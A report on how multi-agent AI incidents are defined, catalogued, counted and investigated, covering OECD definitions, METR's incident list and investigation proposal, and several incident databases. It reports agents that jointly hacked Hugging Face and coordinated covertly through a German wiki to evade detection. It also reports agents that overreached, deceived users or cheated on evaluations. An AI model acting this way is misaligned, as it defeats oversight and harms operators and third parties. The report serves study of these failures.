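# Catalogues of real-world multi-agent failures and the incidents that remain partly unexplained

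## What a multi-agent incident is and what it takes to explain one

A multi-agent incident is an event in which two or more automated programs react to one another and cause harm, nearly cause harm, or break limits set for them. The programs may be simple, like software that reprices goods in an online shop, or they may be assistants that run on large language models and can write code, send messages and spend money. Usually, nobody who started the programs wanted the combined outcome.

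Researchers, companies and public bodies record AI incidents in catalogues, which are maintained collections with stated rules for which incidents to include and how to label them. Explaining an incident is often harder than recording what went wrong, because the cause may lie in one program, in several, or only in the way they responded to each other, and the people who hold the evidence may work for rival firms. Investigators can therefore explain some incidents almost completely and others only in part.

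### Agents, incidents and near misses

An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a task without a person approving each step. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) prefer to reserve the word for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, though they acknowledge that the line between AI agents and other AI systems is not always clear. The broader definition is useful because it includes trading programs and repricing scripts, whose fixed rules can make an interaction unusually easy to study.

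A multi-agent system is a group of agents that interact and adapt to one another's behaviour. Each agent works on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. One company may run hundreds of copies of a single model on a joint task, in which case it can hold all the logs. The agents may also work for competitors who have never communicated with each other.

One official definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) sets out the OECD's vocabulary, and the OECD's *Name it to tame it* summarises the main terms. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of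 human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could lead to harm. The phrase "one or more AI systems" means the definition covers multi-agent events, but they have no separate category.

A near miss is an event in which something went wrong but luck, a safeguard or a person's intervention prevented harm. For example, two delivery robots with no rule for who gives way at a crossing are a hazard, and an occasion when they stop just short of colliding is a near miss.

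METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems for dangerous abilities, judges incidents by the limits an agent has breached rather than by harm. METR (2026) plots them on scales of overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection or conceal evidence). An agent that breaks out of its test environment and hurts nobody can rank high for overreach, but under the OECD's definition it has produced at most a hazard, so a count of incidents depends heavily on which test its compilers used.

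A multi-agent incident can be defined as an event that caused or nearly caused harm, or breached set limits, and in which the actions of two or more agents affected one another. Under the last condition, if a thousand copies of a model make the same mistake and none of them reads or reacts to anything another has done, they count as a thousand single-agent incidents. Hammond and colleagues likewise exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system. However, they also discuss correlated failures among similar agents, so the boundary is less clear in practice.

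### Deployment, evaluation, training and demonstration

In deployment, agents do real work for users. An evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do. During training, the developer is still adjusting the model, often by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding good results. In a research demonstration, investigators set up conditions in which they suspect a failure will occur and watch whether it does.

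A demonstration can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens elsewhere, because the investigators chose the conditions. Evaluations are harder to interpret. The evaluator may not have been looking for the failure, but the task is still artificial, and some feature of the test may have provoked the behaviour. Failures in training come from a model that the developer may still change before release. Failures in deployment give the most direct evidence about the world, but they are often the most poorly recorded, and outsiders may have only prices, posts and timestamps to work from.

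Most of Hammond and colleagues' thirteen case studies are experiments or simulations, three of which they ran themselves. Among the few events from real markets are petrol pricing in Germany and the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden collapse in US share prices.

An event can also start in one setting and do its damage in another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns agents that OpenAI was running internally and that together hacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, over several days. A useful record of such an event needs two entries, one for where the agents were supposed to be working and one for where the damage occurred.

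### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures into three types, based on how far the agents' objectives agree and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same objective. To illustrate it, the researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on different driving conventions. One learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, following an Indian convention. Each then chose an action based on another model's descriptions of road scenes. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Each model was following its own convention correctly. A pair trained on the same convention would be a better control than models without the special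 training, because it would help show whether the failures came from the conflicting conventions or from some other effect of the training.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome among agents with partly overlapping objectives where one agent could be made better off without making another worse off. Wars, lawsuits and overfished lakes all qualify. Their example is GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Those models are now old, so the percentage should not be applied to current systems. The mechanism is more durable. When one agent begins to take too much, others often respond by taking more themselves.

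Collusion is unwanted cooperation, typically at the expense of a third party. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices based on competitors' prices, the weather and other data. Margins over regional wholesale prices rose by 28% where two stations shared a market and by 9% across markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted their strategies to collude. However, a rise in margins can show that competition has weakened without showing what calculation inside each program weakened it.

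These labels describe how the agents' aims related to each other and to what people wanted, but not what caused the failure. Hammond and colleagues cover causes separately, under seven risk factors that include unequal information, network effects and destabilising feedback. They add that some failures come from incompetence or vulnerability, whatever the agents' aims. An investigator who does not know what the agents were trying to do has no firm basis for choosing a label, so investigators have to explain the harder cases at least partly before they can classify them.

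### Five questions

An explanation of a multi-agent incident has to answer five questions:

- Which model or program acted, and who operated it?
- What happened, and in what order?
- What rule or reasoning drove each agent?
- What did the interaction add to what the agents would have done alone?
- How did the rule or disposition arise?

Investigators call answering the first question "identification." It takes no effort when a company studies its own test, but sometimes nobody can do it when an anonymous account misbehaves on the open internet. The company that developed the model often isn't the party running the agent, so investigators who match an agent to a known model may still have to find its operator.

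Investigators reconstruct the order of events from logs, ideally with reliable timestamps. Without that order, they can't tell which agent started a chain of errors and which one passed them on. A related research problem, failure attribution, is identifying the agent and the step at which a failed run went wrong.

If an agent follows a fixed rule, investigators can find out what drove it by reading its code or, failing that, may be able to infer the rule from enough pairs of inputs and outputs. Language models are harder to explain. Investigators may have the transcript, a log of the agent's actions, and sometimes also its chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before it acts. That text may omit some of what drove the action, and the action alone reveals even less about its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a model may do something bad for benign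 reasons, and that the reason matters in practice. A simple text filter might stop a behaviour that arose from confusion, whereas a model intent on subversion would find a way round the filter. The post calls the necessary follow-up work "model forensics".

To find what the interaction added, investigators need to compare what happened with what each agent would have done if the others had been absent or had behaved differently. Where possible, they can rerun the incident with that change. If the harm still occurs, the incident involved several agents, but their interaction did not cause it.

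The last question is where the agent's behaviour came from before the event. If the agent followed a fixed rule, somebody chose that rule, perhaps for commercial reasons, but a language model's disposition comes from training, and the behaviour that later caused trouble may be one that nobody chose.

### METR's questions of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 METR published its own proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, not an ability to do so. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the proposal has one group of questions on the scope and character of the misbehaviour and another on its root causes. These groups map onto the five questions as follows.

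| Question | Nearest items in METR's proposal |
|---|---|
| Which model and operator acted | Which models were involved |
| What happened, in what order | The conditions of the incident; which safeguards were active; how the agent's reasoning changed along the way |
| What drove each agent | Whether the agent took active steps to deceive people; whether it would have been willing to do something more severe |
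| What the interaction added | Whether different instances of a model colluded |
| How the disposition arose | Whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the behaviour; whether it emerged suddenly or unexpectedly |
| No direct counterpart | Whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes |

METR's proposal is for cases where a developer already knows, or can quickly find out, that its own models were responsible, so identification is a small item on its list. METR goes beyond the five questions by asking what the agent *would* have done in worse circumstances and whether the planned fix will work. Both matter to anyone deciding whether to keep a model in use.

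The METR list is narrower on interaction. Agents can jointly produce a bad result by colluding, but the driving experiment shows that two models can also do so without either intending it. An investigation that looked only for collusion would miss such cases.

According to The Decoder, the proposal also calls for investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and run automated searches through the training data for similar episodes. For the deepest investigations, METR would add ablation tests, in which researchers remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could supply the basic facts sooner. The developer holds most of this material, so if an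 incident involves agents from two developers, outsiders may need both to cooperate.

### The book that cost $23,698,655.93

A simpler case from 2011 had none of these obstacles. Michael Eisen, in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a researcher in his biology laboratory at Berkeley went to buy a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's out-of-print book *The Making of a Fly*. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. The new copies belonged to two established sellers, profnath and bordeebook. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) explains that Amazon let outside retailers set prices with algorithms that took rivals' prices into account.

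Eisen reloaded the page the next day and found both copies at nearly $2.8 million. He kept watching, and a pattern emerged. Once a day profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.26843,

a rise of nearly 27%. If the price starts at P, it stands at P × 1.26843ⁿ after n rounds.

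Nobody recorded the price at which the climb began. If bordeebook's copy started at $35, about the price of the cheapest used one, it would reach $21.2 million after 56 rounds and pass $23 million in the next. At one round a day, that would take about eight weeks. The assumed starting price makes little difference, since the same climb from $100 would take 52 rounds.

The rule can also be checked against prices that Eisen did see. On the first day, 1.270589 times profnath's $1,730,045.91 gives about $2,198,177 for bordeebook's copy. Two rounds later the rule gives $3,536,674, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57. Ten rounds after the first day it gives $23,698,690, about $34 more than the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Rounding in the published factors is more than enough to explain the gap.

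The spiral also clearly depended on the interaction between the two programs. Against a rival with a fixed price, profnath's program would have settled 0.17% below that price, and bordeebook's would have settled 27% above it. Together they produced a spiral because the product of their two factors was greater than 1. With profnath's factor at 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook above roughly 0.17% would have been enough, while a smaller one would have made the prices drift down. Eisen noted that neither program had a built-in sanity check on its output, so nothing in the software would have stopped the climb.

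On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. Eisen inferred that somebody had finally noticed. Bordeebook's new price was again 1.27059 times profnath's, which suggests that bordeebook's rule was still in force.

Hammond and colleagues mention this case in a footnote to their discussion of collusion and call it harmless. It is a poor example of collusion, because two sellers who raise the price of a $35 book into the millions gain nothing at each other's or the customer's expense when nobody buys it. It looks more like conflict by their own definitions, because the sellers competed for the same customers and both would have done better at almost any ordinary price. We can make this argument only because we know the two pricing rules.

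### Degrees of explanation

Even this incident is only partly explained. Eisen could name the sellers, but he did not identify the software they used or the people who configured it. Profnath's rule kept its copy just below bordeebook's price, probably to undercut it. Bordeebook's rule is harder to understand because it kept its copy more expensive. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook did not own the book. It relied on its better customer ratings to attract an order, and the markup covered the cost of buying the copy from someone else. That is plausible but still a guess. The two rules are enough to explain why the price rose, but we don't know why the sellers chose them.

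Incidents can be more or less fully explained, and the gaps have different sources. Sometimes the evidence no longer exists or belongs to someone who will not release it. Sometimes the terms of an investigation leave a question out. For example, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who carried out METR's work on the Hugging Face incident, treated earlier incidents from training as out of scope. Sometimes investigators have the access they need and still cannot find the answer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched its own training for the origin of biased reasoning that its model Claude Mythos 5 had displayed in a cybersecurity incident, but could not identify a single root cause. It found that such reasoning had declined across its production models and hypothesized that newer training environments were responsible.

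The OECD's definition of an incident depends on harm, regardless of how well anyone understands the event. A catalogue can therefore include fully explained and unexplained incidents on the same terms, and finding the ones with open questions means checking the records one at a time. The records are also incomplete. The OECD's *AI Incidents* warns that the incidents in media and academic publications are probably only a small subset of those that occur.

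## How incident catalogues are compiled and what their counts mean

Anyone looking for multi-agent incidents in the public record has to rely on catalogues built for purposes other than counting them. Some compilers look for harm to people, others for security flaws in agents or signs that agents disobey their users.

### Six catalogues

The Responsible AI Collaborative exists to maintain the AI Incident Database (AIID). Members of the public submit reports, and editors decide which incident each report belongs to. The site's advice to contributors is to submit a case when in doubt. Its examples of incidents include a driverless car that kills a pedestrian and a trading algorithm that causes a flash crash.

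AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a similar collection compiled by hand. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on the news and runs almost entirely on language models. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses the AIID's reports and collects no cases of its own. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language-model pipeline built by Arcola AI processes those reports and has labelled 1,600 incidents by risk, cause and severity.

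The other two catalogues focus on agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry, AIR, of events that became public between 2022 and 2026. In most of them an agent acted, but AIR also includes attacks on AI systems and cases where a person acted on a system's output. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions.

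The AIID and AIAAIC sizes in the table below come from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). Wang, Zhu and colleagues copied both on 17 June 2026. The monitor's figure comes from the OECD's search page.

| Catalogue | Where cases come from | Unit counted | Who labels | Size | Field for multi-agent involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submissions and editors' research | Incident, with its reports attached | Human editors; some optional labels | 1,505 (June 2026) | None required |
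| AIAAIC | Public sources | Incident or controversy | Human curators | 2,249 (June 2026) | None required |
| OECD monitor | News articles | Incident or hazard, as a cluster of articles | Language models | About 17,000 (September 2026) | None shown on entries |
| MIT tracker | AIID | AIID incident | Language models | 1,600 | One of 24 risk subdomains |
| AIR | 17 kinds of public source | Event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | One curator; a second person checks | 487 (September 2026) | One of 12 "attack surfaces" |
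| METR's list | METR's evaluations, company documents, anonymous companies | Act against a user's intention | METR; a language model refines the scores | 44 | None; scores cover overreach and deception |

Kumar and colleagues compared the documented fields of the four general catalogues with their own. None of the four consistently required compilers to record how an agent had acted, such as how much autonomy it had or whether a safeguard had worked.

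### Reports, events and records

A compiler first has to decide what one record stands for. The AI Incident Database (AIID) groups all reports on an event under a single incident number. Its *AI agent systems* page lists incident 1263, a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a group linked to the Chinese state. The campaign had roughly 30 targets and has 34 reports in the database, but it counts as one incident. A name-reading system's reported failure to read some graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona also counts as one incident. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), by the database's lead editor, lists it among the new incidents for May to July.

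AIR has written rules for deciding when events get separate records. A malware campaign gets one record however many files or victims it involves. A vulnerability and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question of harm.

The OECD has to merge reports at the scale of the world's news. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, in a version from 2025, gives the steps:

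1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening. The monitor takes the groups that mention AI.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards groups that seem to have nothing to do with AI incidents or hazards. A larger one, GPT-4o, checks what is left.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the most common verdict decides whether the group is an incident, a hazard or neither.
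4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and labels from three of the articles.
5. The pipeline finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and o3-mini decides whether the new group belongs with any of them.

The pipeline adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become a separate event. Investigators can take months to explain an incident, so articles about their findings may enter the monitor as a new event.

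Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, built another news-based collection and trained a classifier to judge whether two reports describe the same event. They include a report only if it has an identifiable main actor, type of incident and AI system, plus a time or a place, and treat other reports as general discussion. This rule could exclude a report of an unexplained incident, such as one involving anonymous accounts that may or may not be agents, because nobody has identified the accounts.

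Merging and screening can greatly change a total. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor in September 2026. It screened the OECD's entries for actual harm and for a contribution by an AI system, then grouped all the records into incidents. The AIID and AIAAIC together yielded 2,872 incidents, compared with the 3,754 records they held in June. The OECD monitor added 6,129, roughly a third of the number on its search page. Part of the drop comes from overlap between the catalogues and from excluding anything before January 2016, so the missing entries are not all hazards or mistakes.

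### From 602 candidates to 487 records

To find cases for the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), Kumar and colleagues searched 17 channels, including incident databases, security advisories, write-ups by vendors and independent researchers, academic demonstrations, press reports and court records. The search produced 602 candidates. According to the registry's site, the compilers gather leads by source, never by type of attack, so that they can label everything afterwards with one scheme.

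Many of the candidate records were duplicates. The compilers flagged records as possible duplicates if they shared an identifier, source or quotation, had the same vendor and date, or had similar titles. A curator then reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

Each record also needs at least one source that the compilers retrieved and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. They preferred the original source, such as a vendor, a court or the researcher who found the flaw, and accepted a secondary report only with a lower confidence rating. This produced 457 high-confidence records and 30 medium-confidence ones. Another 52 leads had no retrievable support, so the compilers kept them separate and excluded them from all statistics.

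The quotation rule guards against cases that someone half-remembers or a language model invents. But a quotation proves only that a source made a claim, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. They don't always accept a source's description. In 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. The paper on this exploit has "real-world" in its title, but AIR classifies the case as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

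One curator made or settled the first set of labels, and a second person checked all 487 records while able to see those labels. A checker who sees an existing label may accept a doubtful one they would not have chosen, so Kumar and colleagues report no measure of agreement between the two. They mark 113 records as debatable on whether an agent, a person or an attacker acted. Among records in which an agent acted, 33% involved real harm. Reassigning the debatable records could lower that figure to as little as 27% or raise it to as much as 42%.

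The compilers also have a commercial interest. The registry's site belongs to the company Enkrypt AI, while the paper lists its authors' affiliation as Anaconda, a software company, and discloses that their employer sells agent-security products. A seller of security products has a reason to look hardest for attacks, but the paper gives other failures more attention than that incentive would suggest. One of its main findings is that AIR holds 92 failures in which no attacker supplied the trigger, whereas InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, consists entirely of attacks. The compilers plan a corrections process independent of the employer, but it was not running when they froze the data in September 2026.

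### METR's 44 incidents

METR's list is far smaller and draws on three very different sources. Eighteen incidents come from METR's own evaluations of models that companies had shared with it. METR chose them from more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating, picking the ones that looked most interesting in a quick review. The 18 are examples, so their number cannot be used to estimate how often the models cheated.

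Another 24 come from public documents that METR searched with a language-model agent. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which report on the company's testing of its models: 13 for Claude Mythos Preview, seven for Opus 4.7 and one for Opus 4.6. The other three come from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most of the 24 happened during real use. Companies that took part in METR's February and March 2026 assessment shared the last two incidents anonymously.

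METR's count includes seven times as many incidents for Anthropic's models as for OpenAI's, probably because Anthropic described more individual cases in enough detail for METR to include them, rather than because its models misbehave seven times as often. A company that published nothing would have no incidents in the count.

METR sorts incidents by severity into four tiers of overreach and four of deception, based on how much oversight it would have taken to stop or catch the agent, from ordinary limits on a task to an active human investigation. Claude Opus 4.7 then scores each incident within its tier, rating overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the listed incidents involve Claude Opus 4.7 itself. That doesn't prove the scores are biased, but a second grader from another developer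 would be an easy check.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that might have fooled a user who looked more closely. METR found none in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, an incident in which the agent erased the evidence would probably be missing from the list. METR acknowledges that there may be much worse incidents that companies did not notice or report. The list also excludes evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it is closer to ordinary use than a collection of staged tests would be.

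### A taxonomy from 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues made the largest of these agent collections from the AIID and AIAAIC, which together held 3,754 records. Few of those records mention an agent in the title, so the researchers compiled a list of 98 agent products and retrieved the incidents connected with them. They also took all records tagged "agentic" and searched titles for "agent" and "bot".

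The researchers collected 979 records and removed 29 duplicates, leaving 950. They then excluded 255: 135 did not concern an agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 did not arise between an agent and the people who used or encountered it. From the remaining 695, they derived 12 types of failure and arranged them by stage (during the interaction, when something goes wrong, and over time). All 12 types occurred both when a person took part in every step and when the agent worked mostly on its own.

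Two authors independently screened the same 50 candidates to test whether they applied the exclusion rules consistently. Their agreement was 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had passed over contained 23 incidents that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, a third as many as it found. All 23 fit existing types, which suggests that the list of types is more complete than the list of incidents.

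Two repositories yielded 695 agent incidents, while AIR's 17 channels yielded only 487 records. Much of the difference comes from how the catalogues define an agent incident. Wang, Zhu and colleagues include systems with little autonomy, such as the Bing chatbot that declared its love for a journalist in 2023. AIR's rules require a mechanism specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority, and exclude chatbots that only produce bad text.

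The 695 cases are of limited use for studying multi-agent incidents, because the third exclusion rule removes failures that did not arise between an agent and a person. If two agents disrupt each other's work and people only find out later, the case may well be excluded.

### A wiki with three entries and a deleted television season

The OECD monitor has at least three entries about one episode, in which OpenAI's agents used a German programming wiki as a message board. The episode took place in 2026, but *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* puts its start in May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* puts it in spring 2024. The third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, gives no year and combines the wiki episode with the attack on Hugging Face.

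The entries also differ in other details. Two mention more than 15,000 edits, and the third mentions more than 18,000 messages. Two list the general public as the affected party and only reputational harm. The third lists business as the affected party and adds economic or property harm. Counting the entries would give three incidents for two events, and plotting them by the dates in their summaries would place two of the three before the agents existed.

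The OECD's method makes such duplicates likely. News about the wiki probably came out in several waves, and articles published after the four-day window tend to start a new event. The method may also explain the wrong years. A language model writes each summary from three articles, and if they say "in May" without a year, the model may add the wrong one. This is a guess, but all three summaries are labelled as AI-generated, and the OECD states that it does not independently verify what the articles say.

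People can also introduce errors before an incident reaches a catalogue. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a headline reporting that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error. A record based on the headline could have named the wrong cause even with a genuine source and an accurate quotation.

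Wang, Alam and colleagues found this while checking incidents before rebuilding them as tests. Language-model agents compared each of the 253 records with the most detailed source available, such as a company's account of what went wrong or a statement by the victim. The check confirmed 168 records as they stood and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. Two records, including the television case, conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

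Nearly a third of the records contained a mistake, but fewer than 1% were wrong about the event itself. Most of these mistakes are harmless for someone who wants to know whether agents have ever deleted a customer's data, but they matter much more to an investigator who has to establish which model acted and in what order things happened. The most detailed source is also often the company whose system failed, and it may have reasons to prefer one explanation.

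### Why a share of records is not a failure rate

In 336 of AIR's records, a generative AI system (one that produces text or other content) acted as an agent. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm, meaning that a real party suffered a real consequence. This percentage is the number in AIR that most resembles a failure rate.

A failure rate would need to include all the occasions on which agents worked and nothing happened, and AIR has no count of deployments or runs. It does not even tell us how many harmful events there were. Suppose that h harmful events and n harmless ones took place, and that fractions a and b of them reached the registry. The share of harmful records is then

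ha / (ha + nb).

In the AIR registry, ha (the number of harmful events that became public) is 81 and nb is 255. The registry is consistent with a total of 162 harmful events, if half became public, or 81,000, if one in a thousand did.

The harmless records are mostly a by-product of security research, as the figures in the appendix to Kumar and colleagues' paper make clear when added up by the way each event became public:

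| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by a researcher or vendor | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 336 | 81 |

Harm occurred in 83% of the cases in the first two rows and about 1% of those in the next two. The overall figure of 24% is a weighted average of these rates. If researchers had published half as many vulnerabilities and demonstrations, with the same small proportion of harm, the overall figure would be about 37%, even though the agents had behaved the same way.

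Kumar and colleagues measured how much the result depends on individual sources. Treating the 336 records as independent gives a 95% range of 20–29%. But one website may supply dozens of records of the same kind, so they also used a cluster bootstrap. They drew websites at random, allowing repeats, took all the records from each, and recalculated the share. After 10,000 rounds, the range was 15–38%.

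Part of that spread comes from a single security research site. It contributed 75 records, none of which involved realized harm, and removing them raises the share of records with realized harm to 31%. Removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Even the wider range reflects only uncertainty within the collection, because resampling websites can't account for incidents that no website covered.

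The same problem can produce a convincing but false pattern. In AIR, 8% of records involving simple assistants show realized harm, compared with 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. Autonomy may be dangerous, but the groups also differ in how their records reach the registry. Researchers publish many vulnerabilities in assistants, whereas fully autonomous agents are more often recorded because something has already gone wrong. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every group had the same mix of disclosure routes. Most of the pattern disappeared, with shares of 42% for assistants, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

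One person's choices have a similar influence on the AIID. The site credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, more than half of the roughly 1,600 in the database, and the next named contributor with 93. The database added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern fake or manipulated media about politics and public figures in Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports about an election there and worked backwards through the local press. His group for agents and cybersecurity has 11 entries. The difference does not show that such incidents in Kosovo were more common than agent incidents worldwide, and Atherton, who is open about his influence on the counts, warns against readings of that kind. He also notes that several agent cases from late July missed the cut-off and would appear in the next batch.

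Allmendinger and colleagues found that organisations providing or deploying AI systems report fewer than 2% of incidents. An incident therefore usually enters a catalogue only if an outsider noticed it and thought it worth publishing.

Comparing two catalogues might suggest how many incidents both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in AIAAIC and 16 in the AIID, with six in both. The same method would give an estimate of 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53 incidents in all, of which the two catalogues list 30.

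The estimate fails because the two repositories are not independent samples. Both rely on public reports, so a famous incident is likely to be in both and an obscure one in neither. This makes the overlap larger than independence would produce, and the estimated total too small. The estimate also leaves out events that never became public. Kumar and colleagues make the same objection to inferring the number of missing events from the duplicates in their own search. The overlap is still small, so anyone who consults only one repository will miss many incidents.

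### How many records involve several agents

Two of the six catalogues have a label for multi-agent cases. In MIT's scheme it is subdomain 7.6, "multi-agent risks". *Unmitigated?* (2026) describes it as covering risks that arise from interactions between agents, either because of the agents' incentives, which can lead to conflict or collusion, or because of the system's structure, which can produce cascading failures and new security weaknesses.

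The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* has interactive charts that can show incidents by subdomain, but its written findings give no number for subdomain 7.6, multi-agent risks, and draw no conclusion about it. The tracker reports on its subdomains page that the overwhelming majority of incidents in domain 7, which covers the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, belong to subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness".

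An earlier set of MIT labels on the AI Incident Database's site gives an upper limit on the number of multi-agent incidents. It covers 988 incidents and assigns 261 to domain 7. Of those, 253 are in subdomain 7.3, which leaves eight for the rest of the domain, including AI that pursues its own goals and AI with dangerous capabilities. The definitions on that page stop at 7.5, so the multi-agent category was apparently not yet available. Even if all eight had belonged in that category, they would have made up 0.8% of the total.

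The true share is probably higher, because the pipeline must assign each incident to a single subdomain. If several agents break into a company's computers together, "security vulnerabilities and attacks" fits as well as "multi-agent risks", and "AI pursuing its own goals" may fit too. When one agent passes along another's mistake, the incident can look like a simple lack of capability. The label would then describe the most obvious feature of the incident and omit the interaction between agents.

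No one has shown that the pipeline reliably recognises multi-agent cases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test in which two people and eight language models labelled the same ten incidents. The better models agreed with the humans' joint verdict about as well as the humans had agreed with each other before discussion. But only two of the ten incidents came from domain 7, so at most two could have tested the multi-agent label. The humans' agreement on the severity of harm was also low, at 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had refined one of the prompts on the same ten incidents they used to evaluate it. They plan a larger study.

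In AIR, "multi-agent system" is one of 12 attack surfaces, the parts or kinds of system that an event directly involved. The paper's results section gives no count for it, although users can filter records by surface on the registry's site. Such a count would need careful interpretation because the label doesn't show whether agents interacted. A flaw in software for coordinating agents could carry the label even if only one agent was running when a researcher found it, while two companies' coding agents might interfere with each other and receive the label "coding agent". Two of AIR's security categories come closer to describing interaction between agents. One covers tampering with messages between agents, and the other covers failures that spread across agents, sessions or workflows, though this includes faults that spread through several sessions of a single agent.

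The OECD monitor has no field for filtering multi-agent incidents, and searching its text brings up research on hazards. OECD's *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges* (2026) describes research on the hazards of interacting agents and records no event in which agents did damage. The search page also lists a September 2026 entry on a study by the start-up Emergence, in which simulated agents developed their own shorthand. Both entries belong in a monitor that includes hazards, but counting them as multi-agent incidents would inflate the total.

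Reading the records individually turns up possible multi-agent incidents in unexpected categories. Among Atherton's 148 new incidents, the economic harms group includes an allegation that pricing software helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices. The robotics group includes a collision involving two Waymo robotaxis and a cyclist. The agents group includes a case in which someone used a coded message to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. Any of the three might meet the definition of a multi-agent incident, but the titles don't show whether the programs affected one another; two robotaxis, for example, can block the same bicycle lane without reacting to each other.

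Compilers need the agents' logs to establish what happened in an incident, but public catalogues rarely have them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that incident reporting relies mostly on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history. In August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed requiring participating companies to disclose certain mishaps involving agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong (Axios, *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026). The plan would not bind companies that stay out, so investigators of an incident between two firms' agents could still have only one side's logs.

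## Trading algorithms and market crashes with disputed causes

In financial markets, investigators often have the logs, because electronic exchanges keep a timestamped record of every order and trade they handle, and regulators can obtain it. Official investigators used such records to study sudden price moves in US shares in 2010, US government bonds in 2014 and the pound in 2016. They could time much of each event to the second or better, but the causes remain in dispute.

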